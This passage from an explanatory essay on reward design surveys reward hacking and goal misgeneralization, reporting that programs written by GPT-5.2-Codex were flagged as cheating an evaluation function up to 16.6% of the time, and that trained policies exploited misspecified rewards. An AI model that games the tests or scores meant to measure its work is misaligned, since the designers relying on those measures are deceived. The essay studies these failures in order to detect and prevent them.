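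| Model writing the programs | Agents can search past results | Programs flagged as cheats | Best score with checker | Best score without checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Only the stronger model's programs cheated, and Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that checking becomes more important as models improve. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models, one task and two runs per setting. The checker also didn't raise the best valid score in any row, and it used tokens that could have gone to writing programs. Its main benefit was that nobody had to know in advance that a score above 3 was impossible. The study doesn't report how many cheats the checker missed, and the checker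 was the weaker of the two models.

Before the search, an agent in AlphaEvolve's interface checks the setup for known loopholes. The mathematicians found this check useful, but cheats remained common, so they ran short experiments, looked at the results, tightened the evaluation function and started again.

A reward program has fewer direct ways to exploit the fitness function, because that function scores the trained policy and not the code. If the two run in the same process, the reward program could in principle change variables that the fitness function reads. Wang and colleagues limit this risk by running generated rewards in a sandbox with a short list of permitted functions. It is more likely that the policy finds a way to score well that the designer didn't foresee. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

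*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports on 67 policies trained on two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Nine reached at least 75% of the success threshold on the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether strange training runs had caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

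Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for how completely each policy had done its task. The table shows the correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores.

| Group of tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tabletop manipulation | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Robots assisting a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

A low correlation can mean that the score is wrong or that people can't see what matters, and both seem to have happened. The raters could see that the humanoids weren't walking properly, but they often couldn't tell whether the assisting robot's tool was touching the patient. As in Eureka's comparison of two runners, people cared about how the robot moved as well as whether it met the target. The two raters agreed less about natural movement than about completion.

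A language model that judges videos misses the same things. On low-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5 deviated from the benchmark about as much as the human raters did. On high-scoring policies, its average deviation was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. Designers can give the judge measurements that a video doesn't show, such as speed and contact force, and can add these to the fitness function once they know which ones matter.

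### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. They proved that when the agent can use any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Unless two reward functions favour exactly the same changes in these frequencies, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

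In the corridor with a weight of 0.2, for example, the best policy under the training reward walks to the goal, but the reward can still steer a half-trained agent away from it. An agent that walks straight to the goal in half its episodes and wanders away in the rest collects 0.68 on average. If it switched to dithering, it would collect 1.15 and never reach the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged.

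Skalse and colleagues also showed that safe proxies exist for a finite set of policies. That result is of limited use here, because the inner loop moves through a continuous range of policies during training. However, the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists, and a learner may never make it.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) studied when the harm appears during training. Suppose an agent divides its time between two activities. Done full-time, activity A adds 5 to fitness and B adds 2, but the training reward gives 3 for A and 4 for B. The agent starts idle and always shifts its time in the direction that raises the training reward fastest.

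| Stage of training | Time on A | Time on B | Training reward | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 43% | 57% | 3.57 | 3.29 |
| Training complete | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At first, more of either activity raises both training reward and fitness. Once the agent has no idle time, it can gain training reward only by replacing A with B, and fitness falls. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same pattern geometrically for reinforcement learning in general. For designers who can put an upper bound on how far the proxy's direction differs from that of the true reward, they also give a rule that stops training as soon as further progress on the proxy could lower the true reward. The rule prevents the fall but may stop training early, and in this example training under the rule could never reach the maximum fitness of 5.

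An outer loop can measure fitness, so it doesn't need such a limit. It can change the reward or shorten the training, but its evaluation of a reward then depends on how long training lasts. The reward in the table scores 3.29 if training ends when the agent's time is full and 2.00 if it continues. Searches that test rewards in short runs and then train the winner for much longer, as Text2Touch did, risk missing a later drop in fitness unless they check fitness again along the way. Nobody measures intent directly, so the designer has no similar signal for when to stop the outer loop.

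Testing a proxy on existing data is not enough either. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) show in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. Training moves the policy into situations that were rare in the data, where the error may be large. They also prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but a designer would have to know how low the error must be.

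### What policies do in new settings

A designer who uses a trained policy somewhere new depends on the training reward and the fitness function still agreeing there.

Searched rewards don't become more like the benchmark's own reward during a search. The BIRD study measured the distance between the two after removing any potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means they have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On the tabletop tasks, the best rewards from three systems, including Eureka, were about 0.2 from the benchmark's. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the benchmark's own didn't produce better policies. The measurement used situations that a competent policy visits, so the gap could be larger elsewhere.

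Eleven participants in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted rewards that worked when food and water were close together but not when they were in opposite corners. A search that tested only the close layouts would have accepted these rewards.

A policy can also generalize badly when its reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. During training, going to the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward.

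Evolution is the best-known comparison. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and people inherited rewards, such as the taste of sugar and the pleasure of sex, that helped their ancestors survive and have children. Many people now eat more sugar than is good for them, and many use contraception when they have sex. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses evolution to illustrate how a search that optimizes one objective can produce a system that pursues another.

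Pope (2023) rejects evolution as a guide to AI in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities extend to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. Pope argues that evolution could shape only the brain's rewards and learning process, whereas AI developers train the system's behaviour directly. This objection is strong when developers train a policy on the score they care about, but weaker for the systems here, because their outer loops, like evolution, act on behaviour through a reward and a learning process. Singh and colleagues based their framework on evolution for that reason.

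Human ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for pursuing it. A designer can include fitness in the training reward, as Eureka does when it adds a bonus for success. A designer can also test a policy in new settings and search again within days, while evolution needs many generations. And it isn't clear that evolution failed in terms of genetic fitness. There are more than eight billion people, although birth rates in many countries are now too low to keep the population stable.

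Evolution therefore shows that a reward can diverge from the fitness that selected it, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. Designers can test for it in a reward search by training some agents on the winning reward and others on the fitness function itself, in environments that the search never used, and comparing the agents' fitness.
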